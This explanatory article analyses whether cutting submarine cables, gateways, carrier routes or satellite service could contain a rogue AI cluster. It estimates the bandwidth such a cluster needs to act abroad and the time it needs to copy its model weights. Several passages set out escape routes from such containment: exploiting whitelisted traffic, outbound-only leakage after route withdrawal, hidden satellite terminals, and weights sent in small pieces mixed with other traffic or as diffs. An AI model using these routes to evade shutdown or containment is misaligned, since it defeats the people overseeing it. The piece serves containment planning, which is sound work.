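# Submarine cables, internet shutdowns and whether a rogue AI cluster could act through them

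## How a country connects to the internet, and the question about rogue AI

A submarine cable is a fibre-optic cable on the seabed that carries internet traffic between countries. TeleGeography, a telecommunications research firm, counts 596 such systems in service and says they carry over 99 per cent of the data moving between continents. Some countries have dozens of cables, while others depend on one or two, on fibre across a neighbour's border, or on a single state-run carrier. Several governments have used this dependence to impose internet shutdowns, which are deliberate cuts to internet access or severe restrictions on it.

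It also bears on a newer worry about rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. If a rogue AI ran on a group of computers at a single site in such a country (a rogue cluster), nearly everything it did abroad would have to pass through those few links. Whether cutting the links could contain it depends first on how they work.

### One message on its way abroad

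Suppose a coastal country has one submarine cable, and a computer in a data centre there sends a short message to a server in Frankfurt. *Beneath the Waves* (Munga, 2025), a study of Africa's cables, reports that Liberia and The Gambia are among the countries with one cable. The computer splits the message into packets and labels each with the numerical address of its destination. The packets cross the building's local network and enter the national backbone, the long-distance fibre between towns. The backbone carries them to the international gateway, the carrier or facility through which traffic enters and leaves the country.

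The packets next reach the landing station, the building on shore where the submarine cable meets the networks on land. Equipment there turns the packets into flashes of laser light and feeds electricity into the cable. The glass fibres are about as thin as a hair, and the cable is about as wide as a garden hose for most of its length. Light travels through glass at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a 6,000-kilometre cable adds about 30 milliseconds each way. At the far end, a second landing station passes the packets to a foreign carrier, which delivers them to Frankfurt.

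The reply then has to come back. Most internet connections start by sending packets in both directions, so blocking either direction usually stops them.

A country can also send traffic to a neighbour over a terrestrial link, which is a fibre or microwave connection over land. *Enhancing the Resilience of Submarine Internet Infrastructure* (Internet Society, 2025) reports that when a cable serving Bangladesh failed in 2023, the country stayed online by sending traffic over land to India and using copies of popular content already stored in Bangladesh. Operators in Ghana and Benin did something similar through Togo in 2024. But a land link can still leave a country dependent on a single landing point. Kenya has cross-border links to five neighbours, including Uganda and Ethiopia, but as Munga points out, every cable on the Kenyan coast lands in Mombasa. Traffic that leaves Uganda through Kenya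 therefore still depends on that town.

### How routers find the path

The internet consists of autonomous systems, each a network or group of networks that one organisation runs under one routing policy. Their routers direct packets using routes they exchange through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Cloudflare (2023), an internet infrastructure company, describes BGP as the standard way for networks to share which blocks of addresses they can reach.

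Suppose there are three autonomous systems. A is the data centre's network and holds a block of 256 addresses, B is the national gateway carrier, and C is a foreign carrier connected to everyone else. A's router announces the block to B's router. B's router passes the announcement to C with the path "B, A" attached, and C's router sends it on to the wider internet as "C, B, A". When the server in Frankfurt answers, routers along the way look up the block, find that path and forward the packets to C, then B, then A.

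Now B's operator withdraws the announcement. C's router deletes the path and passes the withdrawal on, and within minutes no network abroad has a path to the block. The cable still carries light and A's computers still run. But if A had also bought a connection from D, a carrier across the land border, the path through D would survive and B's withdrawal would achieve very little. How hard it is to disconnect a country this way therefore depends on how many of its networks have foreign neighbours of their own. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) explains that Iran has two main networks of this kind, the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) and a research institute that mostly serves universities.

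### Four places to cut

The crudest way to cut a connection is to sever the physical cable. Ships' anchors, fishing gear and the occasional earthquake damage submarine cables about 200 times a year worldwide, and most people never notice because traffic moves to other cables. A country with only one cable can't reroute traffic this way. Repairing a break at sea takes a specialised ship, which has to find the cable, lift it and splice in a new piece. The *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience Report of the Working Groups* (2026), a report for the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, found that repairs are getting slower in some regions, partly because of permits and a shortage of ships. If a cable were cut to contain one data centre, everyone else who shares it would lose it too. Disconnecting the fibre inside the landing station has the same immediate effect but takes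 only minutes to undo.

Power is the second weak point. A fibre-optic cable longer than 150 kilometres needs electricity for the repeaters that strengthen its signal, according to *Subsea Cables*, a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency (Bafoutsou, Papaphilippou and Dekker, 2023). Either landing station can normally supply it, so the cable loses power only if both fail. But the station at the near end still needs power for its own equipment to pass traffic to the networks on land. Its batteries and generators last only a few hours without fuel deliveries.

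The other two methods do not interfere with the cable or its power. One is route withdrawal, which B's operator used in the example and Iran used in part in 2019. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) analysed archived BGP records in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* and found that the share of Iran's allocated address blocks visible from abroad fell from 85.1 per cent to as low as 54.7 per cent. Governments seem to use this method rarely. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Master and Garman in which BGP-based censorship ranked last among eight methods across 70 countries, perhaps because changed announcements also disrupt routers outside the censor's network.

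Withdrawal removes only the directions for packets coming in. If the gateway still holds directions to foreign networks, packets may still go out, and a receiver abroad set up to accept data without replying could collect them. This gap matters more for an AI than for a person trying to load a web page. Some foreign carriers drop packets whose return address has no known path, which would close the gap, but the country making the cut does not control whether they do.

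In a traffic discard, the operator leaves every route announcement in place but sets the gateway's routers to drop packets when they arrive, which engineers call null routing. The routes still look healthy from abroad. According to an explainer in The Conversation, only people inside the affected network notice such filtering directly, and outsiders have to send test packets and see whether anything answers. Iran moved to this method. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that during its shutdowns of 2022 and 2026, 80 to 88 per cent of its address blocks stayed announced while the gateway discarded the traffic.

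An operator can combine methods. On 8 January 2026 TIC withdrew its routes for IPv6, the newer addressing system, which carried under 1 per cent of the traffic entering Iran. Hours later it filtered the older IPv4 traffic at the edge of its network but left most IPv4 routes in place, and it dropped its connections to several foreign carriers, including Russia's Rostelecom, according to Aceto and colleagues.

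Discarding traffic at the gateway appeals to governments largely because, unlike cutting a cable, it allows exceptions. The gateway can block everyone by default and let approved users or services through, which is called whitelisting, so banks and ministries stay online. These exceptions weaken containment, because a rogue cluster with access to an approved user's machine or account might get out along with the approved traffic.

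### Satellites, and who can switch off a terminal

A satellite terminal skips the backbone, the gateway and the landing station. It sends data to a satellite, which passes it, directly or through other satellites, to a ground station connected to the internet.

Older services use geostationary satellites, which orbit 35,786 kilometres above the equator and so stay over one spot. A request and its reply each go up and down once, about 143,000 kilometres in all, which takes 0.48 seconds at the speed of light. Equipment adds further delay. RCR Wireless' *Speeds are up, but latency, uplink drag down non-LEO satellite performance* gives measured medians of 683 and 684 milliseconds for the two big American providers, HughesNet and Viasat. Low-orbit services, of which Starlink is the dominant one, use satellites about 550 kilometres up, which cuts the travel time to 7 milliseconds. Starlink (2025)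 reported a median total delay of 25.7 milliseconds for its American customers at busy hours. A half-second delay is a nuisance on the phone but would hardly affect an AI sending e-mail or giving commands to a rented server.

Capacity probably matters more. HughesNet and Viasat each provide home broadband with three satellites, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *GEO satellite internet from HughesNet and Viasat can't compete with LEO Starlink*, whereas Starlink had passed 10,000 by February 2026 (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2026). A single terminal still carries little data. Starlink's cheaper American plan offers 100 megabits per second down and 20 up in most states, and a cluster sending data out would be limited to the upload speed. Starlink's *Progress 2025* describes much bigger "Community Gateways" at 20 sites in nine countries, which carry 10 gigabits per second each way,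 500 times that upload speed. But these are large fixed installations that supply whole towns and islands, so they are hard to hide, and there are few enough for the company to know each one. Satellite links don't replace cables for a whole country. TeleGeography puts the cost of sending a given amount of data by satellite at 2,800 times the cost by cable.

Both kinds of service need a ground station, but it need not be in the same country as the terminal. A geostationary satellite has about a third of the globe in view and can relay to any station in that area. Starlink's satellites also pass traffic to each other by laser, at over 200 gigabits per second per link according to *Starfield* (2026), a paper on satellite network design. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) reports that traffic from a terminal in Oulu, in northern Finland, came down at ground stations in Germany or Belgium, and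 that a round trip to Helsinki took 85 milliseconds, against 15 by land. If the Finnish government had wanted to cut off that terminal, it would have had no ground station in Finland to close.

The host state can seize a satellite terminal if it finds it. Iran has told the ITU that it has no equipment to locate all the unauthorised Starlink terminals on its territory, and the dispute has been before the ITU's Radio Regulations Board since March 2023. Starlink itself, though, can locate terminals and disable them remotely, and had recently disabled over 2,500 in one area, according to the board's record, *Provision of Starlink satellite services*. The board has urged Norway and the United States, the governments responsible for the system's radio filings, to have the Iranian terminals switched off. It has also concluded that it has no authority to suspend the system's frequencies if they refuse.

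On 5 February 2026 SpaceX, which owns Starlink, cut the signal to terminals in Ukraine that lacked a Ukrainian registration, which worsened communications among Russian units, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research centre. A Reuters story in the Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service* (2025), cites three people who said Elon Musk ordered coverage cut around Kherson in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Starlink can also fail worldwide, as it did for about two and a half hours after internal software in its core network failed (TechAfrica News, 2025).

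Satellite service is therefore quite easy to cut, but a foreign company controls it. A rogue cluster with a smuggled terminal could bypass its host government's gateway, though it would then depend on SpaceX not noticing. Locating a terminal is easier than working out that an AI is using it.

### Would cutting the link contain the AI?

The simplest way to stop a cluster is to turn off its electricity. Cutting its internet link is worth considering when no one is both willing and able to do that, perhaps because the host government protects the site, armed groups hold the area, or no one has identified the building. Some links can be cut from outside the country. In the example above, C's operator can disconnect from B or discard B's traffic without asking anyone in the country.

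The effect of cutting an AI off from the internet depends on where the AI is. An AI is confined if its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are stored on hardware at one site and it has no working copy elsewhere. A complete cut would leave a confined AI running and able to plan, but it could no longer send instructions abroad or learn what happened there. A dispersed AI already has copies running on other computers, so cutting off one site takes away that site's computing power but leaves the other copies running. The scenarios of AI takeover cover how an AI might spread like this, but the last step could be a simple file transfer over the same link that a later cut would sever, and by then the cut would be too late to confine the AI.

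An AI's earlier actions may still have effects after it is confined. Confinement doesn't reverse payments it has already sent. People it has hired may keep following its instructions for a while, and ordinary programs on rented foreign servers keep running until someone stops them or the bill goes unpaid. A helper could also carry a disk containing the AI's weights across the border, which internet gateways can't prevent.

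Cutting a country's international gateway leaves its domestic network running unless the government shuts that down too. Iran has built a National Information Network so that services inside the country can work without outside connections. A rogue AI cluster inside a country cut off this way could still reach that country's hospitals, factories and government offices. Cutting the data centre's own connection would protect them, but that requires a cooperative local carrier and some confidence that the data centre has no satellite link.

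Nobody has found a rogue cluster of this kind, so the evidence is indirect and comes from broken cables, shutdowns and attempts to cut off groups of people. Some of it applies equally to an AI, because a router set to discard all traffic drops a packet whether a person or a program sent it. Shutdowns are a less reliable guide. They have to silence millions of people with phones across a whole country, whereas a cluster sits in one place and draws a lot of power. But a government that cuts off its citizens usually accepts some leakage, and a leak too small to matter politically might be enough for an AI that needs to send only text.

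## How many countries depend on a few cables, landing stations or carriers

Many countries, particularly small islands and the least developed countries, depend on a small number of cable systems, as ITU has warned. TeleGeography (2026) maps 1,893 landing stations and 694 cable systems, of which 596 are in service and the rest are not yet. The map doesn't give a figure for each country, so researchers have to work it out themselves, and their results don't always agree.

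### Countries with one cable

*The digital divide in state vulnerability to submarine communications cable failure* (Franken, Reinhold and colleagues, 2022) has the fullest worldwide count. It covers the international submarine cables and terrestrial links to neighbours of 169 coastal states and territories as of mid-2020. It excludes satellites, domestic cables and cables that serve only military bases. Fifteen places had one cable and no terrestrial link. Nine of these are UN members: Guinea, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Palau, the Republic of the Congo, São Tomé and Príncipe, the Seychelles, Sierra Leone and Tonga. The other six are the Cook Islands, Gibraltar, New Caledonia, Niue, and the Micronesian states of Pohnpei and Yap.

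Another 28 places had two or three cables and at most two terrestrial links. A second cable doesn't always provide much backup. If Iceland lost its largest cable, the other two would still provide 59 per cent of its capacity, but Uruguay would keep only 4 per cent if it lost its largest. Uruguay's connection would then be slow for a whole country, though probably ample for a single building that sends mostly text.

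The list has changed since 2020. Comparitech, a consumer technology website, lists two newer cables for the Seychelles, PEACE and 2Africa. It also counts five island nations with one cable in 2026 and names three of them, Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu, none of which had an international cable in the 2020 data. *Hazards and resilience of subsea telecommunications connections for small islands*, a 2026 study of 24 islands and island groups by Yeo, Clare and colleagues, uses counts from TeleGeography's map and lists one international cable each for Palau, the Solomon Islands, Tonga and Vanuatu. Comparitech instead lists two cables for Palau and a second for Tonga, the Hawaiki system between Australia and the United States. The study is probably more reliable on which cables work now, because it separated cables in service from planned ones and its team includes a TeleGeography employee.

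The combined lists show 13 sovereign states with one cable and no listed terrestrial link: Guinea, Kiribati, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, the Republic of the Congo, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone, the Solomon Islands, Tonga, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. The count is uncertain because the African entries other than Liberia date from 2020, and some of those countries may have gained a link since. Munga still listed Liberia with one cable in 2025.

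The answer also depends on what counts as a cable. Franken and colleagues counted branches, so a country halfway along a single cable can be counted as having two. That is probably why The Gambia has two in their data and one in Munga's. Comparitech gives Cuba two direct cables to the continent, but one of them belongs to the American government, runs from Guantanamo Bay to Florida and does not serve Cuban networks. ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026) describes dependence on a single cable as a problem for most small island developing states, but in Yeo and colleagues' sample, only four of the 12 places in that category have one cable.

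There seems to be no comparable count of countries with a single landing station. The 13 countries with one cable are a rough minimum, since a country with one cable usually has one international station. Some countries with more cables also have only one station. Samoa had two cables in 2020, but both came ashore in the capital, Apia.

A few coastal countries had no international submarine cable in the 2020 data. Poland and Slovenia were among them but hardly needed one, because their neighbours are well connected. Timor-Leste was in a much weaker position. North Korea connects to the internet over land.

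### Countries with no coast

The Internet Society counts 45 landlocked countries, and the UN classes 32 of them as developing. Their traffic has to cross at least one other country to reach a submarine cable, so they depend on a neighbour's cables and on its government and carriers to keep carrying the traffic. Lesotho is an extreme case because South Africa surrounds it. Being landlocked isn't a weakness in itself, though. Switzerland has fibre running in every direction to countries with plenty of cables.

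A broken submarine cable can disrupt internet access in a country hundreds of kilometres inland. In *Xaminer*, Ramanathan, Sankaran and Abdu Jyothi (2024) combined a map of which internet links use which submarine cables with models of earthquakes, storms and other disasters. They were surprised to find that many landlocked countries were at high risk from submarine cable failures. Chad stood out because it reaches the cables through a few neighbours.

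Outsiders have more ways to isolate a rogue cluster in a landlocked country, because the country's neighbours could stop carrying its traffic without its government's consent. But every neighbour would have to take part, and Chad, for example, has six. If one refused, or never found out about a link, the cluster could stay connected.

Copies of websites stored inside a country might make such a cut easier for the public to bear, because some pages would stay available. The Internet Society found that in 15 of the 32 landlocked developing countries, users could get at least half of the 1,000 most popular web services from a server inside the country. These copies would not help an AI act abroad.

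### Many cables, one stretch of coast

A country depends on its cables, on the sites where they land and on the carriers that run traffic through them. A cable count covers only the first of these. Several cables may share a beach, and one company may own several landing stations. Who loses service also depends on which of the three is disrupted. Closing a landing site stops every cable that lands there, for every customer, while a carrier can discard one customer's traffic on any cable it uses without affecting anyone else's.

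Cables follow the same routes mainly because it is cheaper. A new cable along an established route can use existing landing stations, power equipment and inland fibre. ITU estimates that this cuts the total cost by 15 to 30 per cent. A new landing station and its inland connections can add $15 million to $30 million. More than 80 per cent of new investment therefore goes to established routes. At least 17 cables pass through the Bab el-Mandeb strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, where the water is less than 14 miles wide, and they carry an estimated 17 to 20 per cent of the world's internet traffic.

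Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, use the term "illusory resilience" for connections that look independent to a router but share something physical, such as a trench, a building or a landing zone. They measured how often this happens at the coast, using data from August 2026. They took 68 cable systems with 606 landing points from TeleGeography's public map data and sorted them into 12 long-distance corridors. Within each corridor, they checked whether each pair of cables had landing points inside the same coastal zone, with a radius of 25 kilometres.

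The percentages that result are shares of cable pairs. Eleven transatlantic cables make 55 possible pairs, and 17 of those pairs shared a zone, which is 31 per cent. Sahoo and Acharya then repeated the calculation with smaller and larger zones:

| Corridor | 10 km | 25 km | 50 km |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| East Asia | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| India–Gulf | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Red Sea | 81% | 81% | 81% |
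| Australia | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| East Africa | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Caribbean | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| Baltic | 53% | 67% | 67% |
| West Africa | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Transpacific | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Southeast Asia | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| US–South America | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Transatlantic | 31% | 31% | 31% |

For comparison, about 10 per cent of pairs drawn from different corridors passed the same 25-kilometre test, and some of those pairs do share a hub such as Singapore.

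The top rows are easy to overinterpret. The India–Gulf figure is based on six pairs, which come from only four cables. Even 100 per cent doesn't mean that all the cables land in one place, because two could share a landing zone in India while another two share one in the Gulf. Two cables that serve the same country may also share a landing zone at the far end but come ashore at quite different places in the country itself. Someone planning to isolate a country would need to know where the cables land in that country.

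Sahoo and Acharya also checked the rule against 11 pairs of cables damaged in the same events in 2024, and it identified ten of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two cables in each of those ten pairs had landing points listed at the same spot, so a radius of one kilometre would have found them too. Six of the ten pairs also came from a single incident off West Africa. The pair it missed was in the Baltic, where a ship's anchor probably dragged across both cables, although their landing points are 357 kilometres apart. I find the clustering convincing, but not the choice of 25 kilometres as a measure of danger.

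Carriers share buildings inland as well. Sahoo and Acharya found that one campus in Marseille housed 18 of the 47 large network operators they studied. Outsiders can't easily learn from BGP routing data alone which networks would go down together. To detect shared cables, Sahoo and Acharya looked for networks whose routes disappeared in the same minute during a cable break. None of the 12 pairs they monitored lost routes in the same minute, while randomly shifted data produced a coincidence 44 per cent of the time.

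### How much of a country one carrier serves

A country's dependence on a carrier can be measured by how much of the country's address space lies behind that carrier. Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues (2021) used BGP routes from March 2020 to work this out for 75 countries, with about a billion internet users between them, in *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering*. They chose countries whose networks mostly pay larger carriers to bring in foreign traffic, an arrangement called transit, and rarely exchange traffic directly with networks abroad.

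Their score, country-level transit influence, runs from 0 to 1. For each block of addresses in the country, they checked whether the carrier was on the route that a monitoring point abroad would use to reach it. If it was, the carrier earned

(addresses in the block ÷ all addresses in the country) × (1 ÷ number of network-to-network steps from the carrier to the block).

They added this up over all the blocks and averaged the result over the monitoring points. In a country with 1,000 addresses, a carrier that sells directly to networks with 600 of them scores 0.6. If another 200 addresses lie two steps away, behind a smaller network that buys from the carrier, they add half of 0.2, for a total of 0.7. More distant addresses count for less because their networks are more likely to have other routes that the monitoring points can't see. A carrier scores nothing for addresses it holds itself,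 which matters for Egypt.

In the median country, the most influential carrier handled traffic to 35 per cent of the country's internet addresses. Only Cuba, Libya, Sierra Leone and the Solomon Islands had a carrier with an influence score above 0.75. The leading carriers in Cuba and Libya, ETECSA and LIT, each scored 0.96, while Turkey's leading carrier, Türk Telekom, scored 0.17.

The gap comes from how many other carriers networks can buy from. Cable ownership can't explain it, because all three companies own or operate submarine cables and rank first in their own countries. In Cuba and Libya, nearly every network reached the outside world through the country's main carrier. Turkish networks used several carriers, and the second-largest was not far behind Türk Telekom. If ETECSA withdrew its routes, almost all of Cuba would disappear from the internet, whereas most Turkish addresses would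 stay reachable if Türk Telekom did the same.

Network operators in six of the countries confirmed 27 of the 30 carriers that the study ranked in those countries' top fives. The scores are six years old and cover only IPv4, the older type of internet address. Iran has no score because Gamero-Garrido and colleagues excluded countries where they lacked evidence that foreign traffic arrived mainly through transit.

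### Why few cables need not mean easy to cut

If a small number of cables made a country easy to cut off, the cable counts and the carrier scores should roughly agree. Here are six countries, with Franken and colleagues' counts for mid-2020 beside Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' scores for the leading carrier:

| Country | Submarine cables | Terrestrial links | Leading carrier's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
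| Sierra Leone | 1 | 0 | over 0.75 |
| Cuba | 2 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Libya | 3 | 6 | 0.96 |
| Bangladesh | 4 | 4 | under 0.2 |
| Turkey | 7 | 12 | 0.17 |
| Egypt | 28 | 2 | 0.37 |

Sierra Leone has one cable and one dominant carrier, but countries with many links can also depend on one carrier for nearly all their connectivity, as Libya did with three links by sea and six by land. Bangladesh had eight links and no dominant carrier. Chad has no submarine cable, and its leading carrier scored under 0.2, yet Ramanathan and colleagues rank the country as highly vulnerable to cable failures. The two results are compatible because Chad's networks buy from several carriers, which may all depend on the same few routes to the sea.

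Egypt has many cables but something close to a single gateway. TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Map 2026* (2026) lists about two dozen systems there, some still under construction. Telecom Egypt, the state-owned carrier, sponsors the map and states in it that it owns and operates ten landing stations and links them with ten overland routes. Telecom Egypt's score of 0.37 understates its importance because it excludes the 28 per cent of Egypt's addresses that the company holds itself. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues therefore calculated a wider figure that counts both the addresses state-owned networks hold and those they serve as transit carriers. This figure was 0.72 for Egypt and at least 0.90 for Cuba, Ethiopia, Libya and Yemen.

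The number of cables is a decent guide to how an anchor or an earthquake might affect a country's internet access. It is a poor guide to whether somebody could disconnect the country on purpose, which depends more on the number of independent carriers. Having several independent carriers would mainly hinder someone who controlled only one of them. It wouldn't protect a country from its own government, which can order five carriers to disconnect almost as easily as one.

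Some of the influential carriers are foreign. Lumen, Telia and Cogent, which are based in the United States and Sweden, each ranked among the top five in 24 or 25 of the 75 countries. People outside a country therefore have some power to restrict its traffic, although other paths would often stay open if only one of these companies acted.

These figures all describe whole countries, but a rogue cluster would occupy one site. It would probably buy its connection from one or two carriers, even in Turkey, and a carrier that knew which customer to disconnect could do so without touching the rest of the national network. The national figures matter when nobody has found the site or when the local carrier won't help. The countries with one cable may also be unlikely hosts, because most are small islands whose power grids would struggle to run a large AI data centre. A bigger country with many cables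 and one dominant carrier, such as Egypt, seems more plausible.

### What the maps leave out

Vanuatu has one international cable, but anyone there with a Starlink dish can also connect by satellite, which cable maps don't show. The Maritime Executive's *Vanuatu Illustrates Risks of Thin Subsea Cable Infrastructure* warns that heavy use could congest Starlink in densely populated areas. That would be a bigger problem for a whole country than for a single AI cluster.

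Data on links across land borders is also incomplete. Franken and colleagues took theirs from an ITU map, which showed none for the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2020, although the country has nine neighbours. Carriers may not have built any, or the links may not have been reported. The Internet Society now runs the Open Fibre Data Standard, a common format for describing fibre on land, partly because existing records are patchy. Mobile coverage also crosses borders. Gibraltar is listed as having one cable and no terrestrial link, but phones near its border can pick up a Spanish network.

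Backup contracts are even harder to see, because a carrier may send traffic through a second foreign carrier only when its main connection fails. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring points miss many of these backup routes, so even Libya, at 0.96, could have a few. Someone who cut the main connection might not discover the backup until traffic began to flow through it.

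## How much bandwidth a remote cluster of AI agents would need

The bandwidth a rogue cluster needs depends mostly on what its AI is doing. Sending text takes very little, and loading ordinary web pages takes much more. Copying the AI itself to another country means sending one very large file.

Suppose a rogue cluster runs 100,000 AI agents, all copies of the same model working on separate tasks. If one server with eight AI chips could run 100 agents at a useful speed, the cluster would need 1,000 servers and draw roughly 10 megawatts. That is a substantial data centre, though far from the largest.

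### Writing

Language models write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. An English token averages about four characters, and each plain character takes one byte, or eight bits. Sending everything the agents write therefore needs

bandwidth (bits per second) = agents × tokens per second × bytes per token × 8.

A cluster of 100,000 agents would need 160 megabits per second (Mbps), assuming 50 tokens per second per agent and 4 bytes per token. That is 1.6 kilobits per second per agent, a fortieth of what a traditional phone call uses in each direction.

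Current models generate text at about this speed or somewhat faster. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* lists 78.1 tokens per second for the August 2026 version of a large Chinese model, which would raise the total to 250 Mbps. vLLM, an open-source project for running models, reports 230 tokens per second for each user of an older DeepSeek model. That speed would require 736 Mbps, but most providers report less than a quarter of it, or under 58 tokens per second.

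Each packet usually carries at least 40 bytes of addressing and control data. If the agents sent their text in batches of 1,000 bytes, this overhead would add only 4 per cent. If they sent every token as soon as they wrote it, each 4 bytes of text would travel with 40 bytes of overhead, and the total would rise to 1.76 gigabits per second (Gbps). Chat services send text in small pieces so that users can watch the words appear, but agents trying to save bandwidth would have no reason to do this.

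For an AI that only writes, 160 Mbps is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because most of the text would probably never leave the building. Many models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and agents at one site can send each other messages over the local network. If only a tenth of the text went abroad, the cluster would need 16 Mbps, and ordinary compression would reduce that further.

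### Reading

If each agent also loads one 2-megabyte web page a minute, loading the pages takes about 27 Gbps (agents × bytes per page × 8 ÷ 60), or 167 times as much bandwidth as the writing.

The page size is realistic. HTTP Archive's *Page Weight*, which covers millions of websites, found that in July 2025 the median desktop page was about 2 megabytes for pages other than home pages and 2.86 megabytes for home pages. *Page weight & requests* (2026), which covers about 185,000 sites, puts the typical page at 2.3 megabytes. At that size, the cluster would need 31 Gbps.

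Very little of this is text. The median home page in HTTP Archive's data had only 22 kilobytes of HTML, the code that holds a page's text and structure. Images took up about a megabyte, and JavaScript, the programs that run inside the page, about 700 kilobytes. Agents that fetched only the HTML would need 293 Mbps in total. If they fetched 10-kilobyte pages of plain text instead, they would need 133 Mbps.

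Skipping the rest would leave some pages almost empty, because their content appears only after their JavaScript runs. To avoid this, the cluster could rent a server abroad to load each page in full, extract the text and send only that across the border. It would then depend on a foreign hosting company, which could close the account. The cluster could also keep copies of pages that many agents need, so that it downloaded each one only once.

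Loading full pages also uses upload bandwidth. The typical page in the 2026 data takes 71 requests. If each request is 500 bytes, the agents would upload 473 Mbps of requests, about three times as much as all their writing. That could be an obstacle on a satellite terminal, where uploads are much slower than downloads.

The table gives results for a small cluster and a large one. The figures for calls are based on 64 kilobits per second for voice and 1.5 megabits per second for video, in each direction.

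| What each agent does | 1,000 agents | 100,000 agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writes 50 tokens a second, sends a tenth abroad | 0.16 Mbps | 16 Mbps |
| Writes 50 tokens a second, sends everything | 1.6 Mbps | 160 Mbps |
| Writes 78.1 tokens a second, sends everything | 2.5 Mbps | 250 Mbps |
| Writes 230 tokens a second, sends everything | 7.4 Mbps | 736 Mbps |
| Writes 50 tokens a second, one per packet | 17.6 Mbps | 1.76 Gbps |
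| Reads a 10-kilobyte text page every minute | 1.3 Mbps | 133 Mbps |
| Reads 22 kilobytes of HTML every minute | 2.9 Mbps | 293 Mbps |
| Loads a 2-megabyte page every hour | 4.4 Mbps | 444 Mbps |
| Loads a 2-megabyte page every minute | 267 Mbps | 27 Gbps |
| Talks on the phone | 64 Mbps | 6.4 Gbps |
| Talks on video | 1.5 Gbps | 150 Gbps |

For the same 100,000 agents, the highest figure is more than 9,000 times the lowest. A cluster short of bandwidth could therefore save far more by changing how it works than by shutting down half its agents.

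### Copying the model to another country

The cluster has to send model weights only once. The transfer time is the file size in bits divided by the bandwidth. A one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits, so sending it takes about 22 hours at 100 Mbps and about 13 minutes at 10 Gbps.

A leading open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, takes up about a terabyte. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts its files at 1.56 terabytes. A year earlier, Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gave 958.52 gigabytes for a predecessor with 1 trillion parameters. The newer model has 2.8 times as many parameters, but its files are only 1.6 times as large because it stores each one in fewer bits.

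| File | 20 Mbps | 100 Mbps | 1 Gbps | 10 Gbps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2, 0.96 TB | 4.4 days | 21 hours | 2.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| Round figure, 1 TB | 4.6 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3, 1.56 TB | 7.2 days | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |

Other recent models are similar in size. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the French company Mistral released a model with 1 trillion in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Further compression can shrink the files, usually with some loss of quality. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores most of Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits per parameter, or roughly 0.9 terabytes in total. It runs on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, so the copy would not need a large data centre at the other end.

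Sending a copy of Kimi K3 over a 10 Gbps link would take 21 minutes, so to stop it, someone would have to notice the transfer, decide to act and cut the link within that time. People are unlikely to manage that unless they have agreed on a trigger in advance or automated the cut. At 100 Mbps they would have a day and a half, which is enough time to discuss what to do. But they might not know when the transfer began. An AI could send its weights in small pieces over several weeks, mixed in with other traffic. If the link were cut after nine-tenths of the file had been sent, the part abroad would probably be useless on its own, but sending the rest would take only three and a half hours at 100 Mbps if the link came back.

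A carrier could limit the site's uploads to 10 Mbps from the start, before anyone notices a problem. Uploading Kimi K3 would then take two weeks, but 6,250 agents could still send out everything they write. The cap would therefore be much better at stopping an AI from copying itself than at stopping it from acting.

This calculation matters less if the rogue AI runs on an open-weight model. A program or an accomplice abroad could download the same weights from a public repository, and the cluster would have to send only its notes and instructions. If the AI had retrained itself slightly, it could also send just the changes to the weights. One gigabyte of changes would take 80 seconds to send at 100 Mbps. Slow links give useful warning mainly when the weights are secret, or when the AI has changed public weights so much that the original version is no substitute.

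### Three countries and a satellite dish

Tuvalu, Vanuatu and Niger all have little international bandwidth, but the amounts differ widely. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, had 340 Mbps before 2020. Extra satellite dishes raised this to 640 Mbps in June 2020, and a Starlink Community Gateway supplied up to 3 Gbps in 2025, shortly before the country's first cable, according to Devpolicy Blog's *The Tuvalu Vaka Cable* (2025). At one point the main government building had 73 Mbps, less than half of what the 100,000 agents would need to send all their text.

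Vanuatu's carriers bought over 31.5 Gbps of bandwidth in 2025, up 78 per cent in a year, according to the *2025 Annual Report* of TRBR, the country's telecommunications regulator. Landlocked Niger had 199.8 Gbps of international bandwidth at the end of 2024, Africa Bandwidth Maps reported in *Niger's International Bandwidth Increases By 68% During 2024*.

| Country | International bandwidth | Writing, 160 Mbps | Reading HTML, 293 Mbps | Loading full pages, 27 Gbps |
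|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tuvalu, 2025, before the cable | 3 Gbps | 5% | 10% | 9 times the total |
| Vanuatu, 2025 | 31.5 Gbps | 0.5% | 0.9% | 85% |
| Niger, end of 2024 | 199.8 Gbps | 0.08% | 0.15% | 13% |

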